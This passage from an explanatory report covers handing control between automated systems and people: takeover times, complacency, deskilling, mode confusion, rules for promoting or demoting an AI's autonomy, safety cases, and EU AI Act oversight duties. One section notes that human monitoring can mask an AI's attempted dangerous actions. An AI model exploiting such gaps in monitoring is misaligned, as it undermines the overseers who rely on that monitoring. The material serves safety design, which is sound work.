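| Having a long time available instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Having had eyes closed (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

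Drivers who are given more time to take over from the automation take longer to do it because they don't need to hurry. They may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, which makes them slower but may make them safer. The slowest average takeover came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between being able to take over quickly and being motivated to.

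Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a newer review of 100 articles, compares the meta-analysis with 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the meta-analysis average. Those drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly a customer watching a film would take over.

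Averages are also a poor basis for a time limit because takeover times are skewed by a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve, about 8% of such drivers would need more than 7 seconds and about 1% more than 10. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, lecture slides on the meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

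A very long limit has drawbacks too. Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time than they need improves outcomes up to a point, but too much extra time worsens them. Drivers may then mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose a variable limit equal to the predicted takeover time for the driver and situation plus a buffer. This approach is promising but needs further testing, and it depends on predicting slow drivers correctly.

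### Reacting before understanding

To take over, a driver has to notice the warning, work out what it means, choose a response, move their hands and feet into position, and act. Drivers can grab the wheel before they understand why the car issued the warning. According to Liang and colleagues, the time drivers take to get physically ready changes little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore count a takeover from the first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. This measure doesn't show whether the driver's response was correct.

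The speed and quality of a takeover also depend on partly different factors. In a simulator study, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their reflexive responses. Spare mental capacity had a greater overall effect on how well they took over. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes drivers who do other tasks as potentially "out of the loop", with less awareness of the situation and slower responses.

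Drivers can take much longer to regain full control than to make their first input. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed back control. Regulation 157 allows a car to hand over as soon as the driver holds the wheel and looks at the road, which may be long before the driver is steering normally.

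A log of when a system issued a warning doesn't show when, or whether, the driver perceived it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, added a peppermint scent to an audible takeover request in a simulator. The software gave and logged a cue either with the sound or three seconds before it, and an experimenter then released the scent by hand. Participants later reported smelling it in 8 of 13 trials with the simultaneous cue and 2 of 8 with the earlier one. Technical problems left only 33 usable trials from 18 people, too few to say which timing is better.

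At the weld station, an inspector who taps the "acknowledge" button may not be ready to judge parts, just as a driver with a hand on the wheel may not be ready to drive. A better test of readiness would be to have the inspector judge a few parts with known defects before their verdicts count.

### Returning a task before anything fails

People who have stopped paying attention are especially badly placed to take over, and reliable automation encourages them to stop. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated this effect, which psychologists call complacency, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They noticed 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated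 between high and low every ten minutes. When they had only the gauges to watch, they noticed most failures either way, so the competing tasks were part of the problem.

One remedy for poor monitoring is to give the task back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), using three 30-minute sessions with similar tasks. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly did so. The remaining participants left the gauges to the automation throughout. All groups noticed few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual work, both groups that had received the task back noticed significantly more failures than before.

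The timing of these changes also affects performance. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn (1999), in *Adaptive Aiding and Adaptive Task Allocation Enhance Human–Machine Interaction*, simulated flights that were busy at the beginning and end and quiet in the middle. Participants benefited when they got help in the busy phases and an extra task in the quiet one. The benefit disappeared when the schedule was reversed.

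An amber light at the weld station resembles that mismatched schedule because it gives the inspector more work when the images are poor and other stations may be turning amber too. In the 1996 experiment, by contrast, participants got the gauges back at a planned time and did not have to take over from a failing system.

### Help triggered by the operator's body

The automation could also respond directly to the person's state. Wilson and Russell (2003), in *Real-Time Assessment of Mental Workload Using Psychophysiological Measures and Artificial Neural Networks*, recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat and breathing in seven people during a set of flight tasks. A neural network recognised rest with 85% accuracy, low difficulty with 82% and high difficulty with 86%.

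Wilson and Russell later used such a network to control when drone operators received help (*Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, 2007). Operators performed better with help at moments of high workload than with no help, and the improvement was significantly greater than with help at random moments. Help also worked better when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered it for each operator individually instead of using a group average.

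As with the image monitors, most alarms can be false if the problem is rare. If the operator were overloaded 10% of the time, only about 35% of the network's overload reports would be right at the accuracy measured in 2003. Bernabei and Costantino add that the equipment can be expensive and intrusive, that the thresholds differ from person to person, and that the data raise privacy problems. They think triggers based on external events, such as a change in the surroundings, are easier to apply.

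Signals from the person and from the AI can also call for opposite responses. Letting the AI decide more would normally help an overloaded inspector, but if the lamp is failing at the same time, the AI should decide less. The plant can then only slow the line, hold parts or bring in another inspector.

### Level and timing

In *The Effects of Level of Automation and Adaptive Automation on Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload in a Dynamic Control Task*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both the level of automation and the share of time it was active. Participants performed a control task while also monitoring a gauge. The control task switched between manual control and a low, intermediate or high level of automation, and was automated for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Kaber and Endsley compared these nine combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

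The level of automation mainly affected the main task. Participants performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels gave them a better understanding of the situation but did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. The share of time under automation mainly affected how heavy the workload felt and how well participants monitored the gauge. More automated time left them more attention for the gauge.

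The two benefits did not simply add up. The level of automation with the best performance did not do best when combined with the longest automated periods. A plant therefore can't assume that the best level from one test and the best schedule from another will work well together. For the weld station, the plant would have to test the whole amber rule with its inspectors, including how long amber usually lasts.

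### Who decides when to switch

Operators who switch modes themselves know that the mode has changed. Bernabei and Costantino report that adaptable automation, in which the operator controls these changes, leads to greater acceptance, more appropriate trust and better situational awareness. In some of the experiments they reviewed, operators also reported less workload, fatigue and anxiety than with adaptive automation. In others, a hybrid arrangement gave the best performance and the lowest workload.

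Results from individual experiments are more mixed. Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012), in *A Comparison of Adaptive and Adaptable Automation under Different Levels of Environmental Stress*, trained 36 people for three hours on a simulated process control task and tested them for four hours, partly in loud noise. One group chose the level of automation themselves. The system changed it for the other two, responding to events in one group and to the participant's performance in the other. No group clearly performed best. The people who chose for themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose own performance triggered the changes reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

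Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012) found the opposite effect on workload in *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*. Participants who controlled the level of automation themselves had a higher workload than those whose level changed with their performance, but they detected changes better and were more confident in their decisions. Choosing a mode is itself a task, so the workload it adds probably depends on how much else the operator has to do.

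Operators who can change the level of automation may also do so too late. Bernabei and Costantino note considerable scepticism about leaving this choice to operators in complex, critical work. For the weld station, this supports letting both the inspector and the monitor tighten the rules, rather than relying on the inspector alone.

### How much has left the laboratory

These experiments mostly used simulated flight or process control. The few manufacturing applications that Bernabei and Costantino found were mainly in assembly, where much of the work is still manual. These include a prototype self-adapting assembly system, several robot cells and a method for sharing tasks between a worker and a robot. One project tested adaptive solutions in several branches of manufacturing and reported improvements in production, safety and well-being.

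Many of the other experiments were simulations, and their results were often too specific to apply elsewhere. Bernabei and Costantino also report that no study of adaptive automation in manufacturing had evaluated operators' situation awareness or their actual trust in the automation. Research on drivers and pilots suggests that both matter a great deal in a handover. A plant that wants to introduce an amber mode therefore has little direct evidence of how its inspectors will react.

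For processes with a high risk of accidents, Bernabei and Costantino recommend as much fixed automation and as little human interaction as possible. This avoids handovers only as long as the automation works.

### When more automation makes failures worse

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a system takes over later stages of the work, such as deciding, or does more within a stage. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and, less consistently, had a lower workload. But they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

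The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. At the weld station, an amber mode that keeps the network's markings but returns the decision to the inspector would reverse that change. It is uncertain whether this would help right away, because the experiments compared degrees of automation and did not follow people as they switched between them. The meta-analysis also combined the results by statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the effects but not their size.

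Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) disputed how far the finding applies. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they tested licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-offs. Experienced crews with rich displays may be able to keep track of automation that a student in a simpler experiment could not follow. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. Designers can therefore reasonably treat the effect as a warning, but its size in skilled work is unknown.

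### Losing the skill

Complacency can set in within an hour, while skills fade more slowly and their loss may go unnoticed as long as the automation works. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

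In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

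The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of it. If the drop came from lost skill, it would matter directly for any fallback that relies on people. If the plant measured an inspector's detection rate at 80% before introducing the AI, the rate could be lower after a year of green lights.

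### A system that was on but not working

Even a skilled, attentive person can respond wrongly if they misunderstand what the automation is doing. This is mode confusion. In July 2013 it contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2014), in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, reconstructed the sequence:

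1. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode for changing altitude.
2. The altitude set in the system was 3,000 feet, ready for an aborted landing, so the aircraft began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. This put the autothrottle, which normally controls the speed, into a mode called "hold". It was still switched on, but it no longer controlled the speed.
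5. The speed fell well below the target of 137 knots, to about 103. The crew noticed at around 200 feet and tried to abort the landing below 100 feet, when it was too late.

The board blamed the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, the crew's poor monitoring of the speed, and their late decision to abort. It also found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot contributed, and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had explained these systems inadequately.

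In the terms used for the weld station, the autothrottle's scope *A* had shrunk while the pilot believed it was unchanged. The display showed the word "hold", but the pilot would have needed to notice it and remember what it meant. A similar mistake could happen on a factory floor where amber means "recheck half of the passed parts" at one station and "approve every pass" at the next. An inspector who moves between them might leave parts unchecked because they believe the AI isn't allowed to pass them. A display that reads "AI may only reject, you decide every pass" is harder to misread than a colour.

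Regulation 157 guards against this sort of confusion. When the driver takes over, the car must not automatically switch to another function that continues to steer or control the speed. Otherwise the driver might feel the wheel move by itself and assume the car is still doing all the driving. Emergency braking and similar protections stay on, and the car may gradually reduce its steering support as the driver gets used to being in control.

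### How often to change modes

Frequent changes keep people practised. Participants in the 1996 experiment monitored better after ten minutes of manual work, and drivers in the meta-analysis resumed control a second faster the second time. But every change can also cause mode confusion, and the person needs time to adjust. Bernabei and Costantino warn that switching too fast can degrade performance, while switching too slowly can bring help too late. They add that the right frequency is hard to determine.

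A simple model shows why no single frequency suits every task. Suppose an inspector's detection rate drops by *r* percentage points for each hour since they last judged parts themselves, and a period of manual work restores it. Let *P* be the number of hours between these periods, and let *k* be the cost of each changeover, measured as percentage points lost multiplied by hours. Then

average loss = *rP*/2 + *k*/*P*, which is smallest when *P* = √(2*k*/*r*)

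If the inspector's detection rate is 60 points lower for the first five minutes after each changeover, *k* is 5. If the rate declines by 10 points an hour, the best interval is one hour, and the average loss is 10 points. Changing every 15 minutes would raise the loss to about 21 points. If the decline is only 2.5 points an hour, the best interval is two hours. These numbers are invented, but a plant could measure both the drop after a changeover and the hourly decline by inserting known defects.

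In the model, the plant chooses when to hand over to the inspector. A monitor that triggers a handover because conditions have worsened does so at a bad time, when the images are poor, the queue is growing and the inspector may not know the cause. Most of the evidence that manual work helps comes from planned returns to it in a working simulation. That evidence therefore supports regular practice in green mode more than sensitive thresholds that often turn the light amber.

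Practice in green mode does not have to let more bad welds through. At 42 parts an hour, a ten-minute session covers seven parts, of which 0.7 are bad on average. If the inspector decides alone and misses 20% of the bad parts, 0.14 escape per session, compared with 0.07 if the AI decides alone and misses 10%. The plant can instead hide the AI's verdict until the inspector has given theirs, and pass only parts that both accept. If their errors are independent, 0.014 bad parts escape per session. The plant can also use the disagreements to help judge how good the inspector still is.

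Practice is harder to arrange in a car. The system could ask the driver to take over for a few minutes on an empty road in good weather, but a driver who sees no reason for the request may treat it as a false alarm and respond more slowly to the next one.

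## What evidence and law require before a mode may change

After the weld station has turned amber and the inspector has taken over, someone has to decide when the AI may pass parts again. Restoring a permission takes more evidence than withdrawing it, because withdrawing it without good reason usually means lost output, while restoring it too early can let bad welds reach people whose safety depends on them.

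### Why one failure outweighs hundreds of successes

Let *L* be the cost of keeping a fit AI in a stricter mode than it needs, and *H* the cost of promoting an unfit one to a looser mode. Promotion makes sense when

*P*(unfit) × *H* < *P*(fit) × *L*

If *H* is 99 times *L*, the plant should promote the AI only when it is at least 99% sure that the AI is fit, and demote it as soon as that confidence falls below 99%. The ratio of *H* to *L* sets the same threshold for both changes, but promotion takes more evidence because a failure changes the plant's confidence much more than a success does.

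Suppose a fit AI fails once in 10,000 operations and an unfit one fails once in 100. A failure multiplies the odds that the AI is unfit by 100, while a success multiplies them by only 0.99. If the AI was 99% likely to be fit, a single failure reduces that probability to about 50%, and it takes about 460 successes in a row to bring it back to 99%.

Demoting an AI needlessly can cause problems, and even a justified demotion does not always help. *Safe-SDL* mentions laboratories that heat materials above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. A person can't supervise anything that fast, so moving the AI to a mode with human monitoring would add no protection. Safety has to come from automatic shutdown and limits on the energy in the process.

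### The promotion rule for self-driving laboratories

For laboratories where AI runs experiments, *Safe-SDL* sets conditions for promoting the AI from level 2, where it works under continuous human monitoring, to level 3, where it works alone within a strictly defined ODD while a person stands by. Promotion typically requires hundreds of successful operations. An incident or a violated constraint automatically triggers demotion, and the AI can't advance again until people have found the root cause and verified the correction.

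Without this last condition, a laboratory could promote the AI after any 300 successes in a row. An AI that fails in 1% of operations would eventually reach that mark without improving, after an average of about 1,940 operations and 19 failures.

The rule also depends on detecting failures. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that produced the intended substance along with an unexpected by-product of the same mass. The standard analysis could not tell the two apart, so the system recorded a success, carried on and ended up with a complex mixture. The laboratory then added a second method of analysis. Nobody was hurt, but before that change the step would have counted as a success towards promotion.

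Human monitoring can hide failures too. If a person at level 2 stops nine in ten of the AI's dangerous actions, the AI could attempt something dangerous in almost 10% of operations and still cause incidents in fewer than 1%. At level 3, nobody would be watching closely enough to stop most of those attempts. A laboratory therefore needs to count every human intervention, and every command its safety software rejects, as a failure of the AI.

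### How much 300 successes prove

If an AI fails with probability *p* in each operation, and the operations are independent, the chance of *n* operations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The table applies the formula to a laboratory that completes 20 operations a day.

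| Operations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5 days |
| 300 | 1% | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 years |

*Safe-SDL* says the record should be long enough to validate the safety claim statistically. On that principle, the number of successes required has to rise with the possible harm. Hundreds are enough if a failure spoils a sample, but far too few if it releases a toxic gas, because 300 successes don't rule out a rate of one release every five days.

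Even a good AI can fail such a test. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 operations without a failure. An AI that is ten times better has a 74% chance. A plant can allow for bad luck by accepting one failure, but then it needs about 470 operations instead of 300 to show a rate below 1%.

The operations must also include cases that test the failure in question. At the weld station, that failure is passing a bad weld, so only bad welds can be used to measure how often it happens. If 1% of parts are bad, 300 parts contain about three bad ones, and an AI that catches all three could still have a miss rate of up to 63%.

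Runs in easy conditions have the same weakness. Suppose 290 of the 300 operations took place in good light and ten in poor light. The upper bound on the failure rate in poor light is 26%, because it rests on only ten operations. An AI that fails on one in five dark images would have an 11% chance of showing no failures in those ten. The monitor makes this bias worse because it switches the AI off when conditions deteriorate, so a long record in green mode consists mostly of easy cases.

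A plant can gather stronger evidence about the AI without letting it act on its verdicts. In amber mode, the network can keep judging every part while the inspector decides, and the plant can compare their verdicts afterwards. Engineers can also replay stored images of known bad welds at different brightness levels. Laboratories can use a digital twin, a simulation updated with sensor data from the real equipment. Even 30,000 simulated runs prove little, however, if the simulation leaves out the fault that matters. *Safe-SDL* recommends continually comparing the simulation's predictions with real results and considering restrictions on operations while the two differ systematically.

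*Safe-SDL* reports no data on how its promotion rule performs, and the paper's first version defers deployment results to later versions. The rule is a sensible default for modest hazards, but when hazards are severe, the laboratory also needs other protection that works even if the promoted AI is wrong.

### What a safety case has to cover

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the system can change modes, the safety case must cover those changes as well as the modes themselves.

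| Part of the argument | Example of a claim at the weld station | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each mode | In amber, no more than an agreed number of bad welds escape | Inspectors' detection rate at amber workload |
| Each transition | Staff find and hold the parts that the AI passed since the last good reading | Timed drills |
| The monitor | The light turns amber before the AI's miss rate exceeds its limit | Tests with dimmed lamps and disconnected sensors |
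| The time between modes | Few bad parts move on while the switch takes place | Detection and response times, multiplied by the flow of parts |

The number of possible transitions grows quickly as modes are added. Three modes have six and five modes have twenty, counting each direction separately. Designers can reduce the number by forbidding some transitions, such as a direct return from red to green.

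Neither mode's rules fully describe the transition between modes, so it is easy to overlook. *Safe-SDL* has a protocol for laboratory operations that borrows from databases. The system locks the equipment an operation needs, simulates the operation and checks the result against safety limits, then carries out the operation and confirms the outcome. If a step fails, the system aborts and rolls back. Unlike a database, however, a laboratory can't always be restored to its earlier state, for example after two liquids have reacted.

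*Safe-SDL* also describes an AI that planned to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicted a spike to 300°C, so the system rejected the command, and the AI changed its plan to drop-by-drop addition over 30 minutes. If a fault elsewhere in the laboratory demoted the AI ten minutes into that addition, stopping the drops would probably be safe, but stopping the cooling could be dangerous. The safety case has to state which actions the system finishes after a demotion, which it stops, and who is responsible in the meantime.

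Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) note in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that people often question whether a level 3 car can look far enough ahead to give its driver time to take back control. They consider it cleaner to take the driver out of the loop completely, as at levels 4 and 5. That removes the handover to the driver, but the car still needs a safe way to stop by itself.

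Evidence about the modes alone is insufficient, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose engineers have shown that a machine causes harm once in a million hours in each of its two modes when conditions suit the mode. In poor conditions, green mode causes harm once in a thousand hours.

| Situation | How often | Rate of harm | Harms per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green in good conditions | 95% of the time | 1 per million hours | 0.95 |
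| Amber in poor conditions | 4.95% of the time | 1 per million hours | 0.05 |
| Still green in poor conditions | 0.05% of the time | 1 per thousand hours | 0.50 |
| Changing mode | Once every 10 hours | 1 per 100,000 changes | 1.00 |
| Total | | | 2.50 |

Each mode on its own meets a target of one harm per million hours, but the machine as a whole causes harm 2.5 times as often as the target allows. In this example, halving the number of mode changes would reduce the risk as much as a monitor that reacted instantly and never missed poor conditions. Hysteresis, which reduces rapid switching back and forth between modes, therefore belongs in the safety case as well as the operating manual.

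### Moving part of the argument into operation

A conventional safety case is complete before the system starts work, so its engineers have to assume the worst about anything they can't know in advance, such as the weather or the abilities of another manufacturer's vehicle. Schneider and colleagues argue that the system could resolve many of these unknowns while it runs, and they propose moving parts of the assurance process into operation, an approach called dynamic assurance. Their version is called dynamic risk management.

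The system repeats a cycle of three assessments:

1. **Risk.** It estimates how dangerous the current situation is and how dangerous its own intended actions would be.
2. **Capability.** It checks what its sensors, brakes and other components can still guarantee. ConSerts are one way to do this.
3. **Control.** It plans how to stay safe under these conditions with as little loss of performance as possible.

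ConSerts alone would set a factory vehicle's speed based on the health of its sensors. The full cycle also accounts for its surroundings, so the vehicle could drive faster while the aisle is empty.

The main objection is that the risk assessment becomes another component that people have to trust. If it wrongly reports that an aisle is empty, the vehicle speeds up in an occupied aisle, which a fixed speed limit would have prevented. Simple measures of risk, such as the time until two vehicles would collide, are relatively easy to check, but Schneider and colleagues consider them insufficient because they leave out how road users react to one another. The researchers want systems that imitate human reasoning about risk. Such systems often need AI to perceive the situation, so the check on the AI may inherit the AI's errors. Schneider and colleagues also list two unsolved problems, which are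 how to choose the risk factors and how to choose a criterion that separates safe from unsafe situations.

For machine learning, they follow the same principle as Simplex and propose a last layer of defence that can be simple and conventional. They add outer layers, some of which may contain AI, and these should be good enough that the last layer is never needed.

That answer works well when the dynamic part can only tighten a fixed limit. A faulty assessment then reduces output, but the original safety case still holds. It works less well when the dynamic part is meant to permit more than a worst-case design would, because the extra permission depends on the assessment alone. *Safe-SDL* leaves to future research an ODD that widens as a laboratory gains experience, and says that any such expansion would need a check that it did not increase the actual risk. For now, it is more defensible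 to let the running system choose among modes that people have already approved.

### What the EU AI Act says about oversight

*Article 14* of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state.

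The article doesn't mention modes, but oversight has to match the level of autonomy, so a system with several levels presumably needs suitable oversight in each one. If green allows the AI to pass parts alone and amber does not, one description of the inspector's duties would not cover both. The requirement for a safe halt relates to scope because it lets a person reduce *A* to nothing. But the article doesn't require the system to withdraw its own permissions when conditions worsen.

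One provision requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, if the match comes from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, with exceptions for some police and border work. In the weld station's terms, this is an approval gate with two reviewers, and it applies in every mode.

These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components of road traffic and energy supply. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

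Under the amendment, most of the Act, including Article 14, no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching health and safety requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A robot arm that relies on AI to avoid workers would therefore come under the machinery rules.

Under the amendment, an AI used only for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety is also not a safety component, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety is. A camera that looks for scratches on trim clearly falls outside the high-risk rules. A camera that inspects load-bearing welds is a less clear case. A missed defect could injure someone, but the Act defines a safety component as part of a product or of an AI system, and this camera stays in the factory when the product leaves.

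### When a change needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements of the EU AI Act. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same organisation goes on using the system. *Recital 128* applies this to changes that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, and to changes of purpose. It exempts changes in systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

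The exemption addresses learning, whereas a mode change usually involves a network that stays the same. The most natural reading is that switching between approved modes is simply how the system works and does not modify it. On that reading, changes at a high-risk version of the weld station would probably fall out as follows:

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The monitor switches to an amber mode that the original assessment covered | Normal operation |
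| The network keeps learning within limits assessed in advance | Exempt |
| Engineers add a mode that lets the AI pass parts in poor light | New assessment |
| The plant uses the station for a different purpose | New assessment |

Article 43 thus applies to changes of scope or supervision only if they go beyond what the initial assessment covered. VDA's draft similarly requires approval for a new mode but not for a switch between approved modes. The modes, the thresholds and the rules for promotion therefore all belong in a company's initial assessment.

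Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* notes that these devices must satisfy both the AI Act and medical device law. The firm considers it unclear how the two laws' assessment rules apply to a device that keeps learning after its sale, even though the exemption was written for such systems. Under the separate rule for machinery, a change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned is not a substantial modification.

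The transition rules could discourage companies from adding safety modes. A type of high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the new duties apply is generally exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Adding a monitor and a red mode later might count as a significant change, and the whole system would then have to comply. A company could avoid this expense by leaving the older system at one fixed level of autonomy.

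The technical standards for high-risk AI are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for them. By October they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale. In its non-binding guide to this duty, AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, recommends indicators with preset thresholds and automatic alerts. These alerts prompt people to investigate but don't change the AI's permissions. AESIA adds a stricter rule for the organisation using the system. If the organisation notices abnormal behaviour and can't reach the provider, it must make the necessary changes and suspend use, which reduces the AI's scope.

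### Controllability, aircraft, ships and trains

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 concerns whether people can control an automated AI system. Sharma and Pursiainen summarise its main themes as observing the system, transferring control, reacting to uncertainty and verifying that control works. They conclude that infrastructure operators should accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the AI, interrupt it and take control in time. The specification is voluntary and addresses supervision and handover more than the range of actions the AI may take. Sharma and Pursiainen contrast it with a companion report, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which covers conventional safety functions around equipment controlled by AI. Such a function would limit the AI's scope if it blocked dangerous commands.

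In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out three levels of AI in a 2024 concept paper. Level 1 assists people, level 2 works in a team with them, and level 3 decides and acts with little or no supervision. The levels depend on both the AI's scope and how much authority the person keeps. In level 2A, the AI carries out tasks under a person's direction, while in 2B the two pursue a shared goal and can reallocate tasks in real time. Level 2B therefore allows the changes that adaptive autonomy involves, but assigning an application to that level does not determine when tasks should be reallocated. The AI Act affects aircraft only indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

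The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, distinguished four degrees of ship autonomy in a 2021 review of its treaties. They run from a crewed ship with decision support, through remote control with and without a crew on board, to a fully autonomous ship. The IMO noted that one ship could operate at several degrees during a single voyage. In drafts of its code for autonomous ships, it builds on this by asking designers to define an operational envelope, which corresponds to an ODD, and fallback states for when the ship can't remain inside it. These provisions limit the AI's scope, and the drafts also regulate supervision by keeping a human master responsible for the ship in every mode. The IMO planned a voluntary code first and a mandatory one from 2032.

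Railways classify train operation by grade of automation. A grade 2 train has a driver on board, a grade 3 train has staff but no driver, and a grade 4 train has no staff. The German research project safe.trAIn worked on the evidence that a regional train would need for grades 3 and 4. In *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) reported that no railway safety standard existed for AI that detects obstacles. The project used a human driver as its benchmark and arrived at a target of about 1% for the probability of failure on demand, meaning that the system may miss about one obstacle in a hundred.

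Under the 3/*n* rule, detecting 300 obstacles without a miss would meet that target. But the project has two safety objectives, detecting people on the track and detecting heavy objects such as trees or cars, and each needs its own 300 detections. If the system must also meet the target separately in each of ten conditions, such as night, fog or snow, the total is 6,000. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so the project relied on recorded and simulated test scenarios.

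The project's safety case has five pillars: testing, a suitable development process, redundancy between different sensors and algorithms, an understanding of why the system reaches its answers, and monitoring in operation. Engineers can offset a weakness in one pillar with strength in another. Zeller argues that AI needs stricter monitoring in service than conventional systems because its behaviour is less certain. The project's monitor flags objects that the ODD does not include. In one demonstration, it correctly flagged a shopping trolley, but it also flagged a signal box because the ODD had left it out. Signal boxes are common beside railway lines, so a train that slowed down for each one would lose time.

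| Text | Status | AI scope | Supervision | Changes of mode in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only through the power to override or stop | Yes | Oversight must fit the level of autonomy |
| AI Act, Article 43 | Law, relevant once those duties apply | If a change affects compliance or purpose | If a change affects compliance | Exempts learning that the first assessment covered |
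| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary specification | Little | Yes | Covers transfer of control |
| EASA's levels | Guidance | Yes | Yes | Level 2B allows tasks to move in real time |
| IMO's draft code | Voluntary at first | Yes | Yes | Fallback states outside the envelope |
| safe.trAIn | Research project | Evidence for driving without a driver | No | Monitor flags unfamiliar objects |

UN Regulation 157 sets a timetable for returning control to a driver, which makes it far more specific about a single transition than any of these texts. Articles 14 and 43 don't set a number of failure-free operations that an AI must complete before it gets more autonomy, and the standards that might set one are unfinished. A plant that wants to let its AI pass welds again therefore has to choose its own number, starting from the harm a missed defect could cause.
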